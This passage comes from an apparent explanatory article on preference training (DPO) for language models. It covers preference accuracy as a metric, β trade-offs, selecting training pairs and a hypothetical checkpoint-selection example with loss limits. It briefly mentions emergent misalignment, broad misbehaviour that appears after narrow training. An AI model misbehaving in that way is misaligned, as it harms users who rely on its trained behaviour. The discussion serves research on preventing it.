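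For helpfulness on Llama, selecting pairs seems to reduce the loss by another 1.2 points compared with using random pairs. Nearly all of that difference comes from nine HumanEval problems, so it is weak evidence. The losses from training on the full dataset are much clearer. IFEval fell from 80.6 to 70.7 and GSM8K from 84.9 to 76.3, while with the selected pairs they were 78.5 and 85.6.

Harmlessness gained more than twice as much as helpfulness on both checkpoints. Before training, the checkpoints ranked about 62% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but only about 45% of the harmlessness pairs, so harmlessness had more room to improve on this measure.

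The measure is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. It does not test the answers the model writes. A score of 45% doesn't mean Llama usually gives harmful replies, because the answers in the pairs came from other models and a longer answer tends to have a lower total probability. A higher score doesn't guarantee better replies either. In Najafi and Fyshe's experiments, preference accuracy was highest at the β that ruined the 1-billion-parameter model's answers. Before relying on BALIGN's gains, a team should have people or a reliable judge compare the trained model's replies with the original's.

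Kim and colleagues also repeated the comparison with β between 0.01 and 0.5. A larger β generally preserved more ability but reduced the gains from training, and the selected pairs gave the best trade-off at every value tested. However, the researchers tuned the risk scores on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks they used to measure the loss of ability, so the method may protect other skills less well. The best settings differed between the two checkpoints.

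### Choosing a checkpoint

Each combination of these methods gives another candidate, and versions saved partway through training are worth including too. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task.

Before looking at any results, the team should list the skills its users need and set the largest loss it would accept in each. The tests should include tasks unlike the training data, especially short written answers in a fixed format, since these can fail while multiple-choice scores hold steady. The team can then plot each candidate checkpoint's alignment gain against its worst loss on any skill, because an average would hide a collapse in one skill. The original checkpoint is at zero on both axes.

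In this hypothetical example, a team wants a 4-billion-parameter instruct checkpoint to give better customer-service replies. It will accept a loss of at most 2 points in mathematics and in sorting requests into categories, and it tests each skill with 2,000 questions. For every candidate, it calculates an upper limit on the loss with a one-sided 5% test.

| Candidate | Gain | Maths loss | Sorting loss | Upper limit on sorting loss |
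|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 6.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| The same run, stopped at a quarter | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Full run averaged with the original | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| DPO on a selected 5% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The averaged model gains more than the run stopped at a quarter and loses less on both skills, so the stopped run is off the Pareto frontier. DPO on all pairs has the largest gain but exceeds the 2-point limit on loss by a wide margin. The averaged model's measured loss of 1.4 points is within the limit, but the upper bound is 2.3, so the team cannot rule out a loss above 2 points. About 4,500 sorting questions would be enough for the averaged model to pass if its measured loss stayed the same.

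Only the model trained on selected pairs passes, with an upper limit of about 0.9 points in mathematics. Its gain might still be partly luck, since the team compared several candidates on the same prompts. The team therefore tests it again on 2,000 new prompts and finds a gain of 2.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.3), so the team can now use the trained model. If the interval had included zero, or if no candidate had met the limits, the team should have kept the original checkpoint.
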